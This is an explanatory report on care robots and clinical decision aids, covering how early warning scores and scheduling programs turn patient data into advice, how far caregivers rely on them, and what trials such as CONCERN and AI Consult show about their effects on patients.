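# Care robots and clinical decision aids: how they reduce caregivers' uncertainty, and the risk of trusting them uncritically

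## What care robots and clinical decision aids are, and where they meet

A care robot, or carebot, is meant to assist or replace human caregivers in looking after people who are sick, old, young or disabled. Clinical decision support is software that turns data about a patient into an alert, a risk score or a recommendation for whoever provides the care. Such software dates back to the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the early versions as time-consuming, poorly connected to other systems and often academic pursuits. Care robots reached everyday use later. According to *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), the Japanese government began subsidising their development in 2013, and few other countries have adopted them widely in long-term care.

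In this report, "decision aid" means clinical decision support or a care robot when it gives advice. "Caregiver" means anyone who receives that advice: a clinician (a nurse, doctor or other licensed professional), a care worker in a nursing home, or a relative. For professionals, the advice informs their professional judgement, the trained ability to decide what a particular patient needs when rules and data do not settle the question.

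In each of the following settings, the software advises a caregiver and the robot does not. In a hospital, the wheeled robot Moxi carries medicines and specimens between units, while a prescribing program warns the doctor that two drugs interact. In a nursing home, a lifting robot moves a resident from bed to chair, and the software might be the iCARE tool, a prototype. *Uptake of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Professionals* (Exmann, Hiltunen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool uses a model trained on millions of standard assessment records to estimate a resident's risk of adverse outcomes and the likely effect of a treatment. In a private home, the companion robot ElliQ chats with an older person and delivers reminders. The iCARE tool's developers also built it for home care, so a visiting nurse could consult the same kind of prediction there.

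According to Eggleston and colleagues, Japan's economy ministry requires a robot to sense information, make decisions based on it and take physical action in response. Decision support covers the first two steps and leaves the action to a human. A robot becomes a decision aid when it passes its conclusion to a caregiver instead of acting on it.

### What care robots do

Most robots developed for healthcare perform a single function, according to *VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)*, which lists many of them. RIBA and RoNA lift and reposition patients. Moxi, TUG, HOSPI and Relay fetch and deliver items. A four-legged robot monitors skin temperature, breathing and heart rate from a distance. ElliQ and Hyodol give reminders and hold conversations, and the seal-shaped PARO comforts people with dementia. Other robots draw blood, help with eating,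 bathe bedridden patients or disinfect rooms. The telepresence robot RP-VITA brings advice to the bedside, but that advice comes from a remote physician.

Physical work dominates the research as well. *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards* found reports of robots performing 26 nursing functions. Transfers from bed to chair received the most attention, followed by deliveries and ward rounds. The robots closest to giving advice are those that *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* classes as information and data support, including robots that record patient data or assist on medical rounds.

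### How many of them advise caregivers

No official count of advising robots seems to exist, so any estimate has to rely on surveys done for other purposes. The most detailed is a Japanese study of technology and working conditions in care, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). Researchers sent questionnaires to 19,606 care services in the autumn of 2025 and received 6,875 back. The shares of services that had introduced each kind of device were as follows:

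| Device | Residential and overnight services | Home-visiting services |
|---|---|---|
| Care-record and similar software | 56.4% | 29.2% |
| Monitoring devices | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.2% |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 0.3% |

In 2025, fewer than one in six residential services in Japan had a transfer aid, and about one in thirty-four had a device for conversation. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim, still repeated, that in Japan "nursing care is largely delivered by assistive and social robots", which Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues made in *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* (2021).

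The questionnaire has no category for robots that advise, but its results show that monitoring devices already influence care decisions. Among the 2,705 services using them, 40.4% had replaced fixed night rounds with visits based on the resident's condition, and 35.8% had made rounds less frequent. In such homes, sensor readings strongly influence which resident the night carer visits first. Japanese statistics have long counted monitoring systems as care robots, although a device that only raises an alarm fits the "physical action" part of the definition loosely. If these systems are counted, close to half of Japan's residential services have advising robots, but almost none have a machine that comes to the bedside and recommends something.

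The hospital robots in *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*, a trade-press article from PYMNTS, carry specimens, medicines and equipment or move empty beds. Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* describes robots at a Shenzhen nursing home that lead tai chi, play Chinese chess, fold clothes and listen to residents' stories. A robot in a care home in Jiangsu province comes closer to a decision aid. It reminds carers to reposition bedridden residents and notifies medical staff of unusual changes in heart rate or breathing, according to Chen's *Robôs cuidadores*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN republished on a Brazilian site. Chen gives no figures on how often the robot's prompts are right or how often staff act on them.

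Software without a robot body is much further along than care robots, though its use is also patchier than the publicity suggests. Exmann and colleagues surveyed 151 professionals, mostly physicians and nurses, who care for older people in six European countries and the United States. Of these, 78 used some form of decision support and 34 used a tool that predicts future events. The share of users ranged from 15% in the Italian sample to 90% in the Finnish one. With about twenty hand-picked participants per country, these percentages are weak evidence about whole health systems. Some respondents also named instruments such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and orientation that needs no computer. Even allowing generously for both problems, most machine-made advice on care decisions comes from software without a robot body, and mobile robots that advise nurses or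 doctors remain rare outside trials.

### How a robot becomes a decision aid

A robot can contribute to a care decision by collecting the data a model uses to reach its conclusion. *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* notes that some care settings used social robots during the COVID-19 pandemic to help screen people for symptoms and exposure. In September 2026, Hijera Networks demonstrated an automated excretion-processing device at a showcase in Seoul. The device can predict severe urinary disorders, according to The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026), but the newspaper gives no accuracy figure.

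A robot can also speak a model's advice. Mlakar, Smrke and colleagues (2022), in *A randomized controlled trial for evaluating the impact of integrating a computerized...*, planned to test this on two surgical wards in Maribor, Slovenia. In the planned trial, the humanoid robot Pepper accompanies doctors on their rounds with a tablet attached. A program built on expert rules checks each patient's pain scores, blood pressure, oxygenation and heart rate, and the system alerts the doctor to alarming deviations. The doctor then decides whether to change the treatment. In the comparison group, the robot and tablet are present but provide no information. The researchers planned to include 200 patients and knew of no earlier study that had combined decision support with a social robot. They also expected that the robot's human characteristics might raise trust in the system, which they considered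 a benefit. The paper is a protocol, so it reports no results on trust or patients' health.

A robot can also propose an action and carry it out once a caregiver approves. In such cases, it matters how much of the decision stays with the human. Engineers have a scale for this, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a study of remotely controlled undersea machines.

| Level | What the machine does |
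|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
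| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

Suggestions that a caregiver can accept or change lie at about levels 4 to 6. The Jiangsu robot, for example, is at level 4 when it reminds a carer to turn a bedridden person to prevent pressure sores. A motorised bed that asked a nurse first and moved only if she approved would be at level 5. A bed that announced the turn and went ahead unless somebody stopped it within a minute would be at level 6. The level 6 bed would therefore move even if the nurse was busy elsewhere, whereas the level 5 bed would stay still. The Korea Times reports that one exhibit in Seoul was a bed system that shifts the patient's posture automatically. If no one has to approve the movement and no one gets time to veto it, that bed is at level 7 or above, and caregivers have no suggestion to consider.

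Alerts are harder to place on the scale because an alert like the one in the Maribor plan flags a problem without naming a treatment. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a refinement that rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this scheme, the Maribor system automates much of the analysis but leaves the choice and the action to the doctor. A system can therefore rate low on automation of action and still influence the doctor's understanding of what is happening.

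### Trust and reliance

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with a decision aid's advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording whether people accept or reject the aid's recommendations.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance can lead to commission errors, in which a caregiver acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a caregiver misses a problem because the decision aid did not flag it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is in the case at hand, so a general opinion of the product is not enough. For example, a fall alarm might work well for residents who sit up slowly but badly for one who rolls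 out of bed, and a caregiver with calibrated trust would keep checking on that resident.

*Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* treats trust as one of the strongest influences on whether people are willing to follow a robot's recommendations, but it is not the only one. A carer alone at night with forty residents, in a home that has given up fixed rounds, may sincerely tell a researcher that she does not trust the sensors. She will still rely on them almost entirely, going only where they ring, because she has no time to check elsewhere and the home decided to rely on them before her shift began. The opposite also happens when a doctor speaks well of a program but dismisses its warnings out of habit.

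People's feelings about a machine can also change without changing their decisions. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, a literature review that found only three studies of health professionals' trust in robots, summarises an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues in which 17 physicians and nurses accepted or rejected advice from a robot and from a computer. The participants had a better attitude to the robot, but their trust ratings and error rates were similar for both. An experiment with 17 people could easily miss a modest difference in errors, so the result does not prove that the robot's body had no effect on reliance. It is still a reason not to treat favourable ratings as evidence of what people will do. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes research in which older adults liked a robot with a warm manner but trusted it much less after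 it made a mistake with medication.

### What the dispute is about

Mlakar and colleagues point out that clinicians make decisions while tired, short of time, overloaded with information and unsure. Decision aids are meant to reduce that uncertainty and prevent errors, typically medication errors, by giving timely advice. In *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green describes both the hope that robots will help where staff are scarce and the fear that they will displace human care. Ten of the nurses interviewed for *Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?* doubted that a robot could make nuanced decisions, especially in critical care. Better machines might resolve that doubt, but other objections apply even to a decision aid that is nearly always right. Caregivers may let its advice replace their own search for evidence (automation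 bias) and lose skills they no longer practise (deskilling). Some philosophers add that giving care is itself a good that caregivers could lose. When the advice is wrong and a patient is harmed, there may be no one who meets the usual conditions for being held responsible, which is called a responsibility gap. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* records that programs in the 1970s already raised questions about physicians' autonomy and about who would be at fault for following a recommendation that the system could not fully explain.

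## How patient data become a recommendation, and which uncertainty this removes

How far a caregiver should rely on a decision aid depends partly on how it produces its advice. Hospital early warning scores are a good example because researchers have published most of the steps. These scores estimate which patients on an ordinary ward are about to deteriorate, so that staff can treat them sooner or move them to intensive care. A nurse can calculate the simplest ones by hand, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, by adding up points for abnormal vital signs. Other scores come from machine learning. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from the records of 901,491 hospital admissions in Illinois.

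### From measurements to an alert

A recommendation can draw only on what staff and devices have recorded, and these records have gaps. The eCARTv5 program discards physically impossible entries. Where a new value is missing, it uses the most recent earlier one, or leaves the input empty if there is none. It keeps blood gas and lactate results for only 24 hours, because these change quickly and doctors tend to order them only when a patient is already getting worse. A score may therefore be based on a breathing rate that nobody has measured since the morning, but it looks as current as any other.

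Gaps also differ between hospitals. In one of the three health systems where Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5, staff recorded breathing rates less often. In that system's older records, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, with an AUROC of 0.807 against 0.812. The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a case that ended in deterioration above one that did not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Missing data may not explain the difference, because eCARTv5 did better than its predecessor in later records from the same system, where the gaps were larger.

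The program computes 97 features from the records as inputs to the model. They include age, laboratory results, the time of day, nursing assessments and trends over time. The most influential are the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours, the concentration of oxygen the patient is receiving, the lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours and the heart rate. The oxygen concentration reflects the patient's symptoms but also an earlier decision by staff that the patient needed help with breathing, so the score depends partly on their own judgement. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* that nobody knows whether such models find deterioration that clinicians have not already noticed.

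The model consists of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the breathing rate went above a certain value. eCARTv5 uses gradient boosting, which builds many trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. The developers divided hospital stays into eight-hour blocks and trained the model to predict, from the data at the start of a block, whether the patient would deteriorate before it ended. Because deterioration is rare, they dropped uneventful blocks until patients deteriorated in half of the training examples.

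"Deteriorate" here means dying on the ward or moving from the ward to intensive care. Doctors decide on these transfers, and the researchers could not tell expected transfers from unexpected ones. The model's predictions therefore depend partly on doctors' transfer decisions as well as on how ill patients are.

A model may also be used on patients unlike those in its training data. About 32% of the patients in the Illinois records were Black, against 14% in the hospitals where the researchers tested the model, and sepsis was less common in Illinois (27% against 36%). The model still ranked patients well in the new hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.834, but more of the high-scoring patients deteriorated than it predicted. Simple scores have the same problem. According to *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2*, NEWS2, the current British version, was developed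 without older adults, although they are particularly prone to sudden changes. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that the score also leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results.

The program then converts the model's output into a score from 0 to 100, which is easily mistaken for the percentage chance of deterioration. In the test on older records, only 14.2% of readings at 97 or above were followed by deterioration within 24 hours. A nurse who read a score of 97 as a 97% chance would overestimate the danger almost sevenfold.

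Someone must also decide which score triggers an alert. With the threshold at 93, eCARTv5 caught 51.8% of deteriorations and 9.0% of its alerts were right. At 97 it caught 38.6%, and 14.2% of its alerts were right. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a missed deterioration is compared with a needless check, as well as on accuracy. If a miss is *k* times as bad, an alert is worth sending whenever the risk is above 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 5% when *k* is 20 and about 17% when *k* is 5. A hospital that adopts a supplier's threshold also adopts such a ratio, even if nobody has stated it. A poorly chosen threshold can miss most deteriorations. Edelson and colleagues mention a Stanford study that used a threshold of 65 for the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from the records company Epic. In Edelson and colleagues' own data, that threshold would have caught only 30% of deteriorations.

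Finally, an alert has to reach someone in time. At four of the seven hospital campuses that Edelson and colleagues studied, alerts went to the mobile devices of rapid response nurses, who attend to deteriorating patients across the hospital. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCARTv5, 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for Epic's index. The alert may also come with little explanation. Epic has not published how its index works, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, and Churpek and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-boosted models are hard to interpret.

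The nurse may then examine the patient, call a doctor or dismiss the alert, and frequent false alarms make dismissal more likely. Churpek and colleagues stress that even a correct prediction helps only if it leads to an action and the harm was preventable.

### What a nurse learns from an alert

Suppose an alert covers 1,000 patients, of whom 2% will deteriorate in the next day. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of stable patients it does not flag, is 90%.

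| | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 patients with an alert, 16 will deteriorate, so the risk after an alert is 16/114, or 14%. Of the 886 without one, 4 will deteriorate, a risk of about 0.45%. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, which combines the accuracy of the test with how common the event is:

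risk after an alert = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.14

An alert with 80% sensitivity detects 80% of the patients who will deteriorate, but six out of seven of these alerts are false. There are 49 stable patients for every one who will deteriorate, so even a small error rate among the stable patients produces many false alarms.

The nurse now knows that this patient's risk is about seven times the ward average, which is a good reason to check on the patient. She does not know whether the patient is one of the 16 or one of the 98, what is wrong, or whether treatment would help. Four other patients will deteriorate without any alert, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the other 882.

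Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when an outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. For an event with probability *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Before the alert system runs, the entropy for each patient is 0.141 bits. For patients without an alert it falls to 0.042, but for patients with one it rises to 0.585, because the nurse was nearly sure that such a patient was stable and is now much less sure. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the entropy is now 0.104 bits, so the system removes about 27% of the uncertainty about who will deteriorate. The main benefit is that the nurse knows where to direct her attention.

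These figures also depend on how many of the ward's patients deteriorate. On a ward where 10% do, the same software with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 80 true and 90 false alarms, and the risk of deterioration after an alert would be 47%. On a ward where 0.5% do, that risk would be about 4%.

The sensitivity in this example is generous compared with real scores. Edelson and colleagues compared six of them on 362,926 hospital stays, with the following results for single readings at the moderate-risk threshold:

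| Score (threshold) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Risk after an alert | Risk without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 (94) | 52.2% | 97.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% |
| NEWS (5) | 51.5% | 94.5% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| NEWS2 (6) | 50.1% | 94.2% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| Modified Early Warning Score (3) | 43.7% | 94.6% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| Rothman Index (41) | 51.2% | 92.3% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index (41) | 50.7% | 91.5% | 6.3% | 0.6% |

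When NEWS gives no alert, the patient stays stable for the next day 99.4% of the time. But the figures imply that only about 1.1% of readings came before a deterioration, so a device that never raised an alert would be right almost as often, 98.9% of the time. Sensitivity is higher when measured over a whole hospital stay, because each patient has many readings. At a threshold of 94, eCARTv5 gave at least one alert before 83.8% of deteriorations, but it flagged one stay in five.

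For all six scores, most alerts at this threshold are false, and about half of the readings that come before a deterioration trigger no alert. The ranking of the scores is less certain, because both eCARTv5 studies have an author at AgileMD, the company behind the score, and two earlier university studies found that Epic's index seemed to do better than NEWS.

### A program that learned from nurses

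Early warning scores are based on what happened to earlier patients. Developers can also train a program on the decisions of experienced caregivers. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) describes such a program for a labour ward in Boston, where a "resource nurse" assigns each patient a room and a nurse. With roughly ten nurses, twenty rooms and twenty patients at a time, a twelve-hour shift has far more possible plans than a computer could check.

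A further obstacle was that nobody had written down what makes one plan better than another. Experts can usually name the factors they consider but find it harder to explain how they weigh them. The researchers therefore had seven expert resource nurses play a realistic simulation of the ward for two and a half hours in total. This covered 60 simulated hours and yielded more than 3,013 decisions.

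The program, called an apprenticeship scheduler, learned from these decisions by comparing pairs of options. Suppose a new patient arrives and three nurses are available. Nurse A has no patients, nurse B has one and nurse C has two. The expert assigns the patient to A, which means she preferred A to B and A to C. For each of these two comparisons, the program records how A differs from the other nurse (one fewer patient than B, two fewer than C) and labels the difference "chosen". It also records the reverse difference and labels it "not chosen". It does not compare B with C, because the expert's choice does not show which of them she would have preferred.

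The real comparisons included the type of patient, the type of bed, whether the bed was occupied and what each nurse was already doing. From all these pairs, a decision tree learned to predict which of two assignments an expert would prefer. In a new situation, the program uses the tree to compare every possible assignment with every other one, and recommends the assignment that ranks higher in the most comparisons.

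The researchers tested the scheduler with 15 labour nurses who had not supplied any of the training data. Each played the simulation twice, once with good advice and once with bad advice. The advice named a ward, a bed and a nurse for each new arrival. If the player accepted it, the simulation carried it out, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The researchers generated bad advice by reversing the ranking and recommending the assignment that won least often. Some of this advice was impossible to follow, such as putting a patient in an occupied room, and some was just poor, such as giving a new patient to a busy nurse when another was free.

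The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations (88.4%) and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones (88.2%). The program had evidently learned much of what nurses consider a sensible assignment. The result is weaker evidence that nurses can detect bad advice, because the 112 rejections include obvious errors, such as recommending an occupied room. The acceptance and rejection rates also do not measure the health of mothers or babies. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, a later paper on the same scheduler, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) caution that a high acceptance rate does not show that advice is good, although obstetric professionals had also reviewed what the program learned.

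Some of the rejected "good" advice was worse than the alternative. One room on the ward had cardiac monitoring equipment, which the researchers did not know when the test began. The program had no feature for it and sometimes recommended other rooms for patients with heart problems. The nurses knew about the room and could correct the mistake, but a newcomer to the ward might have accepted the advice.

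A program trained on experts' choices also learns their habits. In separate tests on artificial scheduling problems, Gombolay and colleagues found that the method could learn well from a simulated expert who made mistakes 20% of the time. Those mistakes largely cancelled out because they were random, but a habit that all seven nurses share would not, and the program cannot distinguish it from skill. One physician who tried the scheduler said that in some hospitals junior nurses get the next patient while senior nurses may keep only one. A scheduler trained in such a hospital could learn this custom and present it as the best assignment. A program could also copy the timing of experts' decisions. CRICO's *Association Between Labor and Delivery Unit Census and Delays in Patient Management* (2018) summarises a study of decisions in the labour-ward simulation, in which delays in care increased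 as the ward filled up. Some of those delays may have been sensible prioritising and others a sign of overload, but the program would copy both.

Outside the simulation, getting patient data into the scheduler was again a problem. The scheduler had supplied the advice in the robot-and-computer experiment mentioned earlier, and the researchers then took the robot to a real labour ward. Staff there wrote patient information by hand on a whiteboard. In earlier testing, the robot's vision system had identified handwritten names correctly about 84% of the time, so people had to confirm what it read. Three users asked the robot ten questions over three hours, and three of the exchanges failed because of background noise.

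### Which uncertainty remains

*The Tenerife moment in health professions' education* distinguishes three kinds of clinical uncertainty. Diagnostic uncertainty concerns what is wrong with the patient, prognostic uncertainty concerns how the illness will develop, and therapeutic uncertainty arises when several treatments are reasonable. Therapeutic uncertainty involves both what each treatment would do and which result is worth having. It helps to separate these questions because data can answer the first much better than the second. Other researchers also treat questions of value separately. *Navigating the uncertainty* reports that Pomare and colleagues reviewed 94 articles on uncertainty in healthcare and added ethical uncertainty to an existing classification.

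Early warning scores mainly reduce uncertainty about what will happen to a patient, and do less to clarify the patient's present state. A score like eCARTv5 covers deterioration from any cause, so it can catch many conditions, but its alerts do not distinguish an infection from a failing heart. The nurse or doctor still has to examine the patient and order tests to find the cause. Diagnostic programs try to identify the cause directly, though their answers are also probabilities.

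Predicting what treatment would do is harder. The patients in the training records received care, so the model's risk estimate assumes roughly the care that such patients usually get. If patients with a certain pattern of symptoms rarely deteriorate because staff always treat them quickly, the model will learn that the pattern carries a low risk. A nurse who holds back treatment for that reason could do harm. A 14% risk also doesn't show whether fluids, antibiotics or a transfer would lower it to 5% or leave it unchanged. Tools such as the iCARE prototype are meant to predict this, but to do so they have to estimate what would have happened to the same people under different care, which no record contains.

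The labour-ward scheduler reduces uncertainty about who should look after a patient and where. It estimates which assignment an experienced resource nurse would choose, not what would happen to the patient under each one. That can be very useful to a new nurse on a busy shift, provided that the experts chose well and that the ward resembles theirs. It can also make the decision look more settled than it is. Gombolay and colleagues note that nurses are unlikely to agree on every decision, yet the program gives one recommendation whether the seven experts would have agreed or been divided.

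Patient data do little to reduce uncertainty about what the patient wants. Edelson and colleagues did not specifically exclude patients receiving palliative care, and they counted every death on the ward as a deterioration. If a patient has chosen to die there without intensive care, an alert may be accurate and still prompt the wrong response. The right response depends on a conversation with the patient or the family. *Characterizing uncertainty in goals-of-care discussions among black and white patients* examined 50 such conversations in which patients or relatives asked for information, and found expressions of uncertainty in 40. Questions about how the care system works were the most common, followed by medical questions and then personal ones. A risk score might help with some of the medical questions, such as what to expect from the illness.

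The software still relies on value judgements, but caregivers cannot easily see them, and on the ward they look like facts about a patient or a bed. Setting an alert threshold requires a judgement about how many needless checks are acceptable to avoid missing one patient, and ranking nurses requires one about who should carry the heavier load.

A single number can also hide how uncertain the estimate is. An influential classification by Han and colleagues separates probability from ambiguity, which *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents* explains as a lack of precision about the probability. Two patients may both have an estimated risk of 14%, one with complete and recent measurements and the other with old values and no laboratory results. The second estimate deserves less confidence, but the display may be the same for both. *Manifestations and implications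 of uncertainty for improving healthcare systems* similarly distinguishes risk, where a person can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, from uncertainty, where the list is incomplete or the probabilities are unreliable. More information can reduce this uncertainty but does not remove it. The room with the cardiac monitors was a small example of an incomplete list.

*Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* describes diagnostic uncertainty as partly a feeling, which varies with training, experience and tolerance of risk. The feeling leads clinicians to question the patient further, order tests, arrange follow-up or wait and see, which can delay treatment or lead to unnecessary tests. A decision aid that reduces the feeling may therefore save time and spare patients unnecessary tests. But a screen without alerts can also reduce the feeling while the reasons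 for it remain, and Edelson and colleagues warn that a score that misses deterioration may give staff a false sense of security. In the worked example, a nurse who felt reassured whenever there was no alert would be right about 882 patients and wrong about 4.

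## What decision aids achieve in practice, and what is lost when good advice is ignored

Accurate alerts do not always help patients. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a 2013 randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues, which covered 19,116 patients in one American hospital. A program sent the nurse manager real-time alerts about some of them. The alerts were highly specific, but flagged patients died or moved to intensive care equally often whether or not the nurse manager received the alert. Newer trials give a better case for relying on decision aids, though the size of the benefit varies widely.

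### Effects on patients

The most favourable large trial tested CONCERN, an early warning score that draws on nurses' worries. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more in the record than the rules require. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely look at these notes. CONCERN detects such patterns and displays a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon updates hourly without interrupting their work. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, one of the two lead investigators, says the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. Much of its value may therefore come from showing doctors what a nurse already suspects.

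In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States to see the icon or continue as usual for a year. They analysed 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 with the icon and 27,869 without. The hazard ratio in the table compares how fast an event occurs in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours the icon.

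| First event in the stay | With icon | Usual care | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |

The risk of death was about 36% lower with the icon, or roughly one fewer death per 250 stays based on the raw counts. Hospital stays were also shorter. The paper gives the reduction as 11.2%, but its ratio of 0.914 and its average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both imply 8.6%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The American Medical Informatics Association reports the same figures for deaths and sepsis from the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

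The rise in transfers is consistent with staff acting earlier, but it also makes the death figure harder to interpret. The analysis followed each patient only until the first event, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference in deaths, because at the usual-care rates the icon group would have had about 133 more deaths but only about 58 fewer transfers. Comparing all deaths, including those that followed another event, would settle the question.

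The researchers also left out patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red icon prompted some families to discuss such an order, some of the patients closest to death would have been left out of the icon group. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened often, but an effect this large from a coloured icon deserves a second trial in other hospitals.

CONCERN showed its score to the whole team, whereas Bailey's alerts went to one manager. The two trials differ in too many other ways to prove that this difference was decisive, but it fits the view in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* that results may depend on the whole chain from measurement to response, not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

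Results were less clear in a trial of a generative AI tool that writes its advice in ordinary language. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to the private company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, lead consultations there, often without a senior colleague to ask. The decision aid, AI Consult, sends what the officer types to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns advice with a green, yellow or red signal.

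The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to AI Consult and left 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

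The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while a second had 90 and 585. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions.

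Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so they had less room to improve than weaker clinics would. The officers could also disregard the advice, so the trial measured the effect of offering AI Consult, which may be smaller than the effect of following it.

### Effects on the quality of decisions

AI Consult had clearer effects on the records. When physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. However, officers could copy parts of the advice into their notes, so the better records may partly reflect the software's writing rather than the officers' thinking. Correct antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. The software cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation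 lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

Experiments with written cases can measure decisions more directly. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in 2024, physicians with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did very well. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues in 2025, on decisions about how to manage patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise both trials and the work that followed. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion. The 2026 reviews also found an average benefit for several kinds of diagnostic task, but results varied widely between studies and the risk of bias was substantial.

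Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of these three trials. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, measured how much of the software's advantage carried over to the physicians' own plans. In their study, 250 physicians each wrote treatment plans for nine difficult cases: three without help, three with a search tool and three with MedGPT Clinical Explorer, an AI system. A panel of senior specialists had listed in advance what a good plan for each case should cover, and each plan was scored from 0 to 100 on how fully it covered that list.

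Physicians averaged 53.4 points alone, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with the AI system. The search tool, which used the same knowledge base, was thus associated with more than half of the improvement seen with the AI system. The AI system's own plans scored 32 points above those of unaided physicians and 19 above those of physicians using it. Using the system therefore closed only about two-fifths of the gap between unaided physicians and the system itself.

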